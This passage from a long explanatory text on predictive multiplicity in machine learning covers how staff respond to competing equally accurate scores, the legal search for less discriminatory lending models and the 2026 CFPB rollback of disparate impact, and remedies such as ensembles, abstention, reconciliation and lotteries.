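The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.33 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. The experiment rules out a large effect in absolute terms, but not one that would matter to applicants. Applicants shown with their lower score had about a 4% chance of admission, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chances by more than a quarter. The choice of score would then have decided the outcome for a net total of about 150 people.

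The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were simply following them. It was also close to zero among the applicants with a better chance of admission, those who scored nine or ten on at least one model. But about 45% of the disagreements were by a single point on the ten-point scale, which an officer could sensibly ignore while still taking the scores seriously. The researchers could not tell whether officers discounted such small differences or paid little attention to the scores in general.

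The university also set no threshold at which a score would automatically admit, reject or redirect an applicant. Officers read essays and recommendation letters that might outweigh the score, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. The result is therefore poor evidence about a lender whose staff see little besides the score, or a court where a score triggers a recommendation.

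*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reviews field studies of other decisions, and their findings differ. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher risk scores led to longer felony sentences in Virginia and lower scores to shorter ones, although judges remained lenient towards young defendants and used the scores less over time. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a different score, for defendants awaiting trial, and found that showing it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions.

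Caseworkers sometimes catch bad scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging, but a wrong score is easier to challenge than one of two equally defensible scores. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova is less reassuring, since people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

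Human review can also replace one source of arbitrariness or bias with another. If a judge ignores the score, the outcome no longer depends on which model was chosen, but it may depend on which judge hears the case. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges set harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, Cheng and colleagues found that call screeners reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

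Most of these studies compare decisions made with and without a score, or follow how staff respond to a single tool, so they do not show what would have happened if the deployer had picked another equally accurate model. A deployer with two such models can find out by repeating the admissions experiment on its own staff, without giving anyone a score from a model it knows to be worse. At admission rates like the university's, the experiment would need about 70,000 people on whom the models disagree to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 points.

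## Choosing the competing model that discriminates least

A deployer with several equally accurate models can pick the one with the smallest gap in outcomes between groups, such as men and women. Researchers have worked out this second criterion in unusual detail, largely because a similar question arises in American discrimination law. A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between protected groups, which are defined by characteristics such as race or sex.

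Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, while an equally accurate model approves 57% and 50%. The gap is 15 points in the first model and 7 in the second, so at least 8 points of the first gap are unnecessary for that level of accuracy. The lender therefore can't defend the full 15-point gap by saying that accurate predictions require it.

### Three steps in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as refusing people because of their race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule has unequal effects that the deployer cannot justify. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, and the doctrine later spread to housing and credit. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe the three steps of a case:

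1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice has a legitimate business justification.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same ends with less disparate impact.

Multiplicity makes the third step much more important. If an equally accurate model with a smaller gap exists, the lender could have predicted repayment just as well without the larger gap. Multiplicity also weakens the defence at the second step, since it is odd to call a model necessary when another predicts repayment equally well.

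The law has never settled how good the alternative must be, so it has not fixed the tolerance. Some courts have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", while the federal employment regulator has suggested "comparably effective" and the housing regulator has rejected the "equally effective" standard. Courts have also accepted that an alternative may cost something, without saying how much.

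### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that the company should have to look for a less discriminatory model before it deploys one. A rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or access to build a rival to the lender's model. The lender's developers already compare many models to find an accurate one, and they could record the gap for each with little extra work. Under this proposal, a defendant would have to show at the second step that it had made a reasonable search. The plaintiff could still use the third step to point out an alternative the search missed.

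There is some precedent for this. Soon after the 1971 decision, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. Federal guidelines from 1978 also directed employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. But the housing regulator's 2013 rule required the plaintiff to show that such an alternative existed, partly to avoid making either side prove a negative.

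What counts as reasonable would depend on the size of the gap, the company's resources and what its competitors do. Some changes need no new data. In one study of models for choosing tax audits, for example, switching from predicting fraud to predicting how much money an audit would recover reduced the disparities.

Black and colleagues say that a less discriminatory model "almost always exists", but it may be only slightly less discriminatory. If men and women apply in equal numbers, *d* is the difference between their repayment rates and *e* is the model's overall error rate, then

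gap in approval rates ≥ *d* − 2*e*.

This holds because a group's approval rate can differ from its repayment rate only if the model makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of men and 80% of women would repay. A model with a 2% error rate must have an approval gap of at least six points, while a model with a 20% error rate could approve both groups at the same rate. The gap is as small as six points only if every mistake about men is refusing someone who would repay and every mistake about women is approving someone who would default. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible and find that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings. This finding does not establish whether anyone can learn such a model from the available features.

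The best-known practical test involved Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's features, as well as different training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps in approval rates. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models".

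Black and colleagues point out that the search took most of two years even though the company cooperated, and that Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. They conclude that an outsider is badly placed to run such a search.

The dispute was about how much worse an alternative model could perform and still be acceptable. The monitor counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the uncertainty interval around the original model's performance. That interval widens as the test set shrinks, so a lender with few records would have to accept worse alternatives than a lender with many. It would be fairer to both sides to agree on an acceptable loss of accuracy first, then collect enough data to check whether a model stays within it.

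### Searching with a solver

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, offer a more systematic search. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the records into training data (60%), audit data (20%) and test data (20%), and fit the lender's baseline model to the training data.
2. Run the baseline on the audit data and record the share of good borrowers it refuses and the share of defaulters it accepts.
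3. Choose a measure of the gap. In their experiments, it was the difference between two groups in the share of good borrowers refused.
4. Use a solver to find the linear classifier with the smallest gap on the audit data among those that do no worse than the baseline on either kind of mistake.
5. Compare the new model with the baseline on the test data.

If *f*₀ is the baseline, the fourth step is to

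minimise gap(*f*), subject to

refused(*f*) ≤ refused(*f*₀) + ε₁ and accepted(*f*) ≤ accepted(*f*₀) + ε₂.

A second limit is needed because a limit on accuracy alone would let the new model refuse fewer good borrowers by accepting more defaulters, which could cost the lender a lot of money. The solver uses integer programming, as Marx and colleagues did to measure discrepancy. It returns the best model it has found and a lower bound on the gap for any qualifying linear classifier. If that bound is close to the baseline's gap, the lender has evidence that no qualifying linear model would be much fairer on those data. A non-linear model or one with other features still might be.

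Which model discriminates least can depend on how discrimination is measured. Suppose that among the lender's ten borrowers, Ada, Cleo, Eva, Hana and June are women and the rest are men. The scoring table and the decision tree each approve three women and three men, so neither has a gap in approval rates. But the table refuses one of the three women who repaid and none of the three men who did, while the tree refuses one of those men and none of those women.

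Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three data sets, two types of baseline and three lending conditions. The table shows the results for two of the data sets under ordinary conditions, with logistic regression as the baseline. The groups in the FICO data are people with and without a thin credit file, which lenders use as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The groups in the German data are men and women.

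| Data and measure | Baseline, audit data | Alternative, audit data | Baseline, test data | Alternative, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO: gap (points) | 13.9 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| FICO: good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| FICO: defaulters accepted | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| German: gap (points) | 12.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| German: good borrowers refused | 36.2% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 20.9% |
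| German: defaulters accepted | 30.5% | 28.8% | 34.4% | 62.3% |

The FICO result is impressive because the alternative removed more than three quarters of the gap on people the solver had not seen, though it made slightly more mistakes of both kinds. The German alternative looked perfect for good borrowers on the audit data, which held only about 200 people. On the test data, it accepted 62.3% of defaulters, so lenders would not consider it equally good.

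### Whether the fairer model stays fairer

The gap was smaller on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits. The limits on mistakes carried over to the test data much less reliably. In all 12 audits of the FICO and German data, the alternative accepted a larger share of the defaulters in the test data than the baseline did. In ten of the 12, it also refused fewer good borrowers, so it had mostly become more lenient. A lender could reasonably reply that a more lenient model does not serve the same purpose equally well. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders who find such a model to go back to development rather than deploy it.

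The winning model may look fairer than it is partly because of luck, as in any search for the best score. Suppose a lender measures the gap on 500 men and 500 women, and each candidate model changes 10% of the baseline's decisions. Even if no candidate is actually fairer, the change in the measured gap has a standard error of about two points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the luckiest of 100 would appear about five points fairer than the baseline, so the lender has to check the winner on people it did not use in the search.

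Laufer and colleagues argue that the parties to a lawsuit may have no repayment data beyond the lender's old records. After deployment, a plaintiff can see whom the model approved but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and even approved loans take years to be repaid or default. Measuring accuracy on the old records and the gap in approval rates on recent applicants doesn't solve this problem, because someone could propose a rule that approves only the people in the old records who repaid, plus every recent applicant. If no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap among recent applicants, but it is useless for anyone new.

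No court would accept that rule. But some ordinary methods also memorise their training data, so no sharp line separates the rule from an acceptable model. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how a proposed alternative would perform in future, which measurements on existing data alone cannot settle. They suggest a standard of reasonableness under which the court would consider, among other things, whether the alternative is more complex than the original, since the performance of simpler models tends to carry over better to new people.

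The timing of the search therefore matters. A lender that searches during development can set aside test data, but a plaintiff who searches years later can't, because both sides have already studied the records. The argument supports Black and colleagues' view that the company should search first, though it weakens the claim that a fairer model found on past data proves anything by itself.

### When to stop searching

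Critics of a duty to search object that it has no natural end, because the next model might always be fairer. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a fairer model of equal value is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but they argue that this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in practice. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for a lender that repeats a random training procedure, discards any model that is not accurate enough and keeps the one with the smallest gap.

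The lender first states what it costs to train one more model, *c*, and what a one-point reduction in the gap is worth, *b*. It may stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c* / *b*.

Suppose a model costs $200 to train and the lender values each point at $10,000, so *c*/*b* is 0.02 points. Suppose also that the procedure produces gaps spread evenly between five and 15 points. If the best model so far has a gap of *m* points, one more model will reduce it on average by

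(*m* − 5)² / 20.

When the gap is seven points, that is 0.2 points, worth $2,000, so the lender should train another model. When the gap is 5.6 points, it is 0.018 points, worth $180, so the lender can stop.

A real lender does not know how the gaps are spread across possible models and can measure each gap only on a sample. Hays and colleagues therefore use the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction from training one more. Ordinary confidence limits become unreliable if the lender checks them after every model and stops as soon as the result is convenient. Their limit stays valid however often the lender checks it, so the lender could show the calculation to a court. On public credit and housing data, the true gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

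This answers the objection that the search could go on for ever, but the lender chooses *b*, and one that places little value on reducing disparities can stop almost at once. A court or regulator would have to decide whether its choice of *b* was reasonable. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of the same procedure. Marx and colleagues' solver found conflicts that did not appear in a large pool of ordinary fits, so a lender that has exhausted random retraining may still be far from the fairest model. Hays and colleagues suggest that the lender should then vary other choices, such as the features.

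Lenders already search for less discriminatory models in very different ways. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of people who work in fair lending, reports that a few of them described building thousands of models with different designs and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Participants said that lenders also test for disparities differently, partly because regulators have not made clear how to do it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations with fewer resources compare a few families of model, which is less demanding than tuning one family at length.

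### What a smaller gap does for individuals

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* found that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set can be much less fair than the fairest one in it. A lender that deploys whichever model its random seed produces may therefore impose a larger gap between groups than necessary.

Several models may tie for fairest. When Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 models remained. When models tie, the lender needs another way to choose among them, and that choice will affect the decisions some people receive.

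Long and colleagues found in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) that fairness requirements can make individual decisions more arbitrary. Suppose every accurate model refuses 200 women who are just below the cut-off and have almost the same risk. To close the gap, the lender requires its model to approve 20 more women. Two training runs might then produce models that approve different sets of 20, with the same accuracy and the same gap. The choice of run made no difference to these women before the requirement, but now it could decide whether any one of the 200 is approved.

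The lender still has a reason to choose the model with the smaller gap, because 20 more women get loans under it. But fairness between groups and consistency for individuals are separate aims, so a lender has to measure both.

### The law since April 2026

The legal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has weakened sharply in American consumer credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit discrimination rules, had called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of compliance. But its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed disparate impact from those rules. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a guide by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

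The rule now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test". A neutral-looking criterion breaks the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender whose model has a large but unintended racial gap would not violate the rule, even if an equally accurate model with no gap were available.

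The CFPB based this change mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying on language about the effects of actions, and the agency finds no such language in the credit law. Opponents also cite the credit law's wording, along with a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and a majority opposed the change. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact, and the agency acknowledges that courts have the final say on what a statute means.

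At least two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed one in the federal court for Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Another was already pending in the federal court for the District of Columbia. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the Massachusetts suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

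The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But disparate impact still applies under housing law, including to mortgages, and the CFPB's rule does not change state laws. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (LexBlog, 2026) therefore predicts the largest effects on credit cards, personal loans and most car finance. Employment law is also separate, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it by statute in 1991.

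States are now a focus of the dispute. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB gave a similar reason for its own change, saying that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies.

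Black and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection after the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in 2023. They argue that a developer who compares the racial gaps of finished models and picks one makes no decision about any applicant because of race. They concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns. Their defence therefore applies better to a lender that chooses from a pool of ordinary models than to one that uses a solver to minimise the gap directly, although the solver is more likely to find the model with the smallest gap.

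## Combining models, abstaining or drawing lots instead of picking one

A second criterion such as fairness often leaves several models tied, and the deployer has no good reason to prefer one. The deployer can avoid choosing by letting the models vote, withholding predictions on cases where they disagree, editing the models until they agree, or drawing lots.

### Voting and averaging

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, either by taking a majority vote of their yes-or-no predictions or by averaging their probabilities. The two methods can conflict. If three models estimate an applicant's chance of default at 45%, 45% and 90%, and the cutoff is 50%, the majority vote predicts repayment but the average, 60%, predicts default.

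Voting makes predictions more stable because chance differences between models tend to cancel out. Suppose 60% of the models that a training procedure could produce would refuse a certain applicant. If two lenders each trained one such model, they would reach different decisions about her 48% of the time. If each took a vote of 11 models, they would still differ 37% of the time, but with 101 models only about 4% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues point out that cost, response time and licences often keep ensembles small. Two ensembles from the same procedure can therefore easily give one person different answers.

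Combining more models does not help if half the models the training procedure can produce would approve an applicant and half would reject them. The two lenders would still disagree about that applicant half the time, however many models each trained.

The result of a large vote also depends on the pool of models it draws from. Suppose 90% of the lender's possible scoring tables would refuse Cleo, but only 10% of its possible decision trees would. A vote of 101 tables would almost certainly refuse her, and a vote of 101 trees would almost certainly accept her. Adding more models to each vote makes its result more certain but doesn't make the two votes agree, so the lender still has to choose a pool even though it no longer has to choose a single model.

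Stability is a stronger reason to average models than accuracy is, because an average does not always beat a well-chosen single model. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared ways of using 25 good models on four data sets. Picking one of the models at random for each person gave 1–4% lower accuracy than averaging. But the model that had scored best on separate validation data beat the average on three of the four data sets.

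Ensembles make decisions more stable, but Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that an ensemble also hides the disagreement among its members, which makes its decisions harder for the people affected to challenge. A lender can reduce this problem by telling applicants how many of the models voted each way.

### Withholding a prediction

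Cooper and colleagues let an ensemble abstain when its vote is too divided. Their method fits 101 models to random resamples of the training data and calculates each person's self-consistency, the rate at which pairs of models agree about that person. If self-consistency is at least 0.75, which means that at most 14 of the 101 models dissent, the ensemble gives the majority's prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

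The withheld cases are often ones the models would have got wrong. On census records used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, a single random forest had an average error rate of 17%. The ensemble's error rate was 8% on the cases it still predicted and close to 40% on the withheld cases. But the threshold can leave many people without a prediction. With random forests on the COMPAS data, almost half of the cases would fall below it.

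To withhold fewer cases, Cooper and colleagues tried a second version in which each of the 101 voting members was itself an ensemble, so the members agreed more often. The table shows how both versions affected error rates for different groups.

| Data and kind of error | Group | Single model, on average | Withholding | Withholding after a first vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, false negatives | Women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
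| | Men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| | Other | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| | White | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |

*The census and mortgage results are for random forests, and the COMPAS results for logistic regression. The ensembles' error rates cover only the cases they predicted.*

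Every group's error rate fell, but the gaps between groups did not always shrink. Simple withholding narrowed the gap between men and women from 6.3 points to 4.1. It widened the mortgage gap from 0.7 points to 1.1, and voting before withholding widened it to 2.2. The changes in the COMPAS gap were too small to distinguish from the variation between random splits of the data. Cooper and colleagues emphasise that most gaps were small once they accounted for disagreement between models. This is a reason to distrust a gap measured on one model, but not evidence that withholding predictions makes decisions fairer.

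Withholding predictions can also affect groups unequally. On the census data, the simple version withheld predictions about men more often than about women. Cooper and colleagues rarely saw large differences between groups in how often predictions were withheld. They argue that such a difference may be better than making more arbitrary and less accurate predictions about one group.

Whether abstaining is better depends on what happens to the withheld cases. As Meyer and colleagues note, abstaining often means taking no action, so a lender that abstains on an application has in effect refused it. A person who takes over the withheld census cases has to get fewer than 40% of them wrong to improve on the models. That is not a demanding standard in general, but the records give the least guidance on these cases.

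Banerjee and colleagues distinguish two drawbacks of sending cases to reviewers: the time spent on predictions that were right, and the harm from wrong predictions that nobody checked. In their experiments, a small ensemble typically sent reviewers fewer correct predictions than a very large one would have, but it left more wrong ones unchecked. Banerjee and colleagues assume the reviewer is always right, so the real benefit of review is probably smaller.

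### Using the disagreement to correct the models

When two models give the same people different risks, the deployer can often check which is closer to the truth. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into a procedure called Reconcile. The deployer first sets how far apart two predictions must be to count as a conflict, ε, and what share of people may remain in conflict, α. It then takes records that neither model was trained on and repeats these steps:

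1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of all people.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher risk and those to whom the second does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who actually had the outcome.
4. Find the model and group for which a correction would reduce the error most, and shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the difference.

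Suppose two models predict reoffending for 1,000 people and conflict about 200 of them. The first gives each of the 200 a risk of 30% and the second gives them 60%. Half of them reoffend. Both models are wrong about the group's average, the first by 20 points and the second by ten. Correcting a model lowers its mean squared error by

share of people in the group × (size of the correction)².

Moving the first model to 50% therefore lowers its error by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, and moving the second lowers its error by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. The procedure corrects the first model first. The two predictions are then ten points apart. If ε is five points, the procedure also corrects the second model. If ε is ten points, it stops and leaves the second model at 60%.

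Roth and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that no correction makes a model less accurate. The number of corrections is at most

(*B*₁ + *B*₂) × 16 / (αε²),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the two models' initial mean squared errors. With errors of 0.2 each, a conflict threshold of ten points and an allowed share of 5%, the limit is 12,800. In practice the models converge quickly, according to Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, who first implemented the procedure and tested it on five data sets.

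Although any two models that conflict about many people can be improved until they no longer do, Roth and colleagues explain that predictive multiplicity still arises from restricting the kind of model. Correcting a scoring table adds rules for the people on whom it disagreed with another model, so the result is no longer a plain scoring table. A lender that insists on a plain scoring table may still face a tie that Reconcile would remove.

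In the example, the records show that 30% and 60% are both wrong as averages for the 200 people. They do not show whether everyone in the group had a 50% chance of reoffending or whether some feature separated the 100 who did from the 100 who did not. Roth and colleagues say their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct.

Reconcile can make two models agree while leaving them less accurate than another model could be. In the 100-person example, Marx and colleagues' linear classifiers A and B disagree about the 50 people who have the first feature. Half of those people turn out to be "yes", so Reconcile would move both models' predictions for them to 50% and stop, although a decision tree that used both features would make no mistakes.

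The models still disagree about some people when the procedure stops. Roth and colleagues suggest referring these people to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for them. Either option is practical only because few such people are left.

Deployers usually have more than two models, so Behzad and colleagues apply Reconcile to one pair after another. They find that this works better than averaging when most of the models are wrong about a minority. Suppose nine models give a small group a 40% risk, one gives it 10%, and 10% is correct. The average is 37%. Reconcile compares the models with the group's actual outcomes, so it moves the nine towards 10%. For this to work, the group has to be large enough for the disagreement to count as substantial, and at least one model has to be right about the group.

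Haghighat and colleagues adapt the idea to a pool of 25 models and add two other methods:

- **Outlier correction** looks for past cases whose outcome contradicts a confident average prediction. It reverses the recorded outcome in the training data and fits the models again.
- **Local patching** compares each new person with the most similar people in the validation data. If a model's errors on those people mostly go in one direction, the method shifts its prediction for the new person the other way.
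- **Pairwise reconciliation** takes the two models that conflict most and corrects the one that does worse where they conflict. It moves that model towards both the actual outcomes and the pool's original average, and keeps the change only if the error falls.

The table compares the results with simple averaging. Two models conflict about a person here if their predictions are more than five points apart.

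| Data | Accuracy, best single model | Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy, all three methods | Conflicts, pairwise reconciliation | Conflicts, all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | +0.4% | +0.3% | +0.3% | −99.7% | −98.8% |
| COMPAS | +0.4% | −0.7% | −0.7% | −99.8% | −99.0% |
| Moving home | −0.1% | +1.0% | +0.9% | −90.5% | −87.7% |
| Travel time | +2.6% | +2.6% | +2.4% | −96.1% | −95.6% |

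*Relative changes, averaged over ten random splits of the data.*

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the conflict with little or no loss of accuracy. It did much less to reduce mistakes that the models shared, because it changes predictions only where the models disagree. Adding local patching brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people, but patching alone reduced accuracy on all four data sets, by 4.2% on travel time. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that the five neighbours they used were too few.

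Outlier correction is harder to defend when the records are about people. A borrower like Cleo, who repaid although most models predicted she would default, is evidence that the models are wrong about some people. If the lender changes her record to a default, its models will agree more because the lender has removed that evidence.

These figures measure agreement within one pool of models after the researchers edited it. A lender that started with a different set of 25 models might reconcile them to different predictions. Haghighat and colleagues also propose distillation, which here means training one simple, interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. They report no results for this step, so it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost. The simple model would not copy the predictions perfectly, and several simple models might copy them equally well.

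### Drawing lots

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that a deployer should sometimes deliberately leave the outcome to chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it, perhaps because she needs or deserves it. When there is too little for everyone with a claim, Broome thinks that a lottery still gives something to the people who miss out, because they had a real chance of getting the good.

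If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving each an even chance seems fair. Broome argues that a patient whose claim is only slightly weaker should not drop from an even chance to none. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of her claim. If three people's claims to one place have strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%.

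Predictive multiplicity strengthens this argument because a deployer that always follows one model's ranking acts as if it knew more than it does. If many deployers follow similar rankings, the same people lose every time, as Juan did in Creel and Hellman's example, while separate lotteries would spread the losses.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 1% chance, the second would sometimes get it. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and propose a partial lottery. For example, with 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 get a place outright and the next 250 draw lots for the other 125.

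They tested such lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, aiming to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Among 78,294 people who had received no help, 44% were out of work that long. When models picked the quarter at highest risk, the share was about 63%. A partial lottery like the one above lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

A lottery based on disagreement between models worsened targeting even less. Jain and colleagues fitted 11 models to resampled data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. The rest drew lots, with chances that depended on how many models had ranked them there. With random forests, 32% of the places were decided by lot, and the share of well-targeted places fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. It fell to 63.7% when the same number of places were instead drawn by lot among people near the cut-off.

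Someone who cares only about results could object to even a small loss. Jain and colleagues reply that part of the loss may not be real, since the predictions are too uncertain to show that the top-ranked people would all have benefited more. This reply is convincing for differences of a few tenths of a point but weaker for the decision trees, where a lottery near the cut-off lowered the figure from 62.9% to 58.9%.

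Another objection is that human decisions are already random enough, since judges disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. But this inconsistency does not give people chances in proportion to their claims, and bias can concentrate the bad outcomes on certain groups.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries because defendants do not compete for a limited supply of freedom, and a court has to judge each case separately. Ordinary lending is a less clear case. A lender with enough money can accept everyone who meets its standard, and if Creel and Hellman are right that a single lender owes applicants little, a refused applicant may have no claim that would call for a lottery.

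### What people say they prefer

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults what an organisation should do when two equally good models disagree. Each person considered one of eight situations, ranging from detecting tumours to upgrading airline seats, and chose between pairs of remedies. The table shows how often people chose each remedy when it was offered.

| Remedy when the models disagree | Chosen |
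|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model | 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Use the original model | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Decide at random | 28% |

Before they saw this list, 244 of the 358 people suggested a human decision and ten suggested a random one. The preference for a human was about ten points stronger when the stakes were high. People also preferred the original model to a random choice, although someone who faces the decision once has no more reason to expect a good result from the model than from a random choice. They may value being able to hold someone to a fixed rule.

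The survey probably exaggerates the appeal of human experts. Participants were told that the organisation had checked its model by how often it agreed with experts, so the experts' answers counted as correct. They were not told that their own result depended on the choice of model. Learning about multiplicity did not significantly change how fair they thought the systems were overall, but it might have if they had imagined themselves in Cleo's position.

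Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that human review may be impractical when models conflict about many people. They suggest using an ensemble to reduce the conflicts and sending only the remaining cases to a human reviewer.

### Which remedy suits which decision

A partial lottery suits scarce goods, such as places on a training programme, when the number is fixed and people have claims to them. The deployer can give places to those whom every good model ranks highly and draw lots among those the models disagree about. The deployer should publish the rules first and record the draw, so that nobody can repeat the draw until a favoured person wins. The survey suggests that the deployer will also have to explain why it is using a lottery.

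When models still conflict over a punishment, it is better to decide in the person's favour, for example by using the lowest risk that any competing model gives. This will let some dangerous people go, and more as the pool of models grows, so the deployer should first resolve any conflicts that the records can settle. The survey offers little support for this leniency. People favoured the better outcome less for punishments than for rewards, but the punishments they considered were tax audits, job probation, changed flights and deleted reviews, so their answers are weak evidence about attitudes to prison.

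Withholding a prediction makes sense when a person can review the case with information the models lack. A doctor, for example, may be able to order another scan. The deployer can test whether review helps by giving reviewers past cases on which the models disagreed and whose outcomes are known, then comparing the reviewers' error rate with the models'. If the reviewers do no better, sending them the cases only adds delay.

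A lender that decides thousands of small loans may have no staff to review abstentions and no fixed number of loans to allocate by lot. Averaging its models, after reconciling them where it has enough records, would at least make its decisions less dependent on a random seed. But neither the lender nor the applicant could read the averaged model, even if every model in the pool were a short scoring table.

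## The argument that many good models include a simple one

Instead of averaging its models, a lender could use a single scoring table or small decision tree that people can read. Many would expect such a model to make more mistakes. The claim that more understandable models must be less accurate is called the accuracy–explainability trade-off.

### Two forms of the trade-off

The strong form of the claim is that every understandable model is less accurate than some black box. The weak form is that the best possible model is rarely understandable. Breiman's Occam dilemma is close to the strong form. He also wrote, as Rudin quotes him, that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", which is the weak form.

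A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and Rudin and colleagues give one. On the FICO credit records, a tree with seven end points was about as accurate as boosted trees. The weak form can be true without mattering much. If the best black box is wrong about 20.0% of applicants and the best readable model about 20.3%, a lender willing to accept an error rate half a percentage point above the best can use the readable one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) therefore says that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

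Researchers still disagree about how often a simple model can match the accuracy of more complex ones. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a fundamental drawback of interpretable models, which is that they can represent fewer patterns. *Improving Explanations* (2026) summarises the opposing view, that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is sound in theory but seldom appears in practice.

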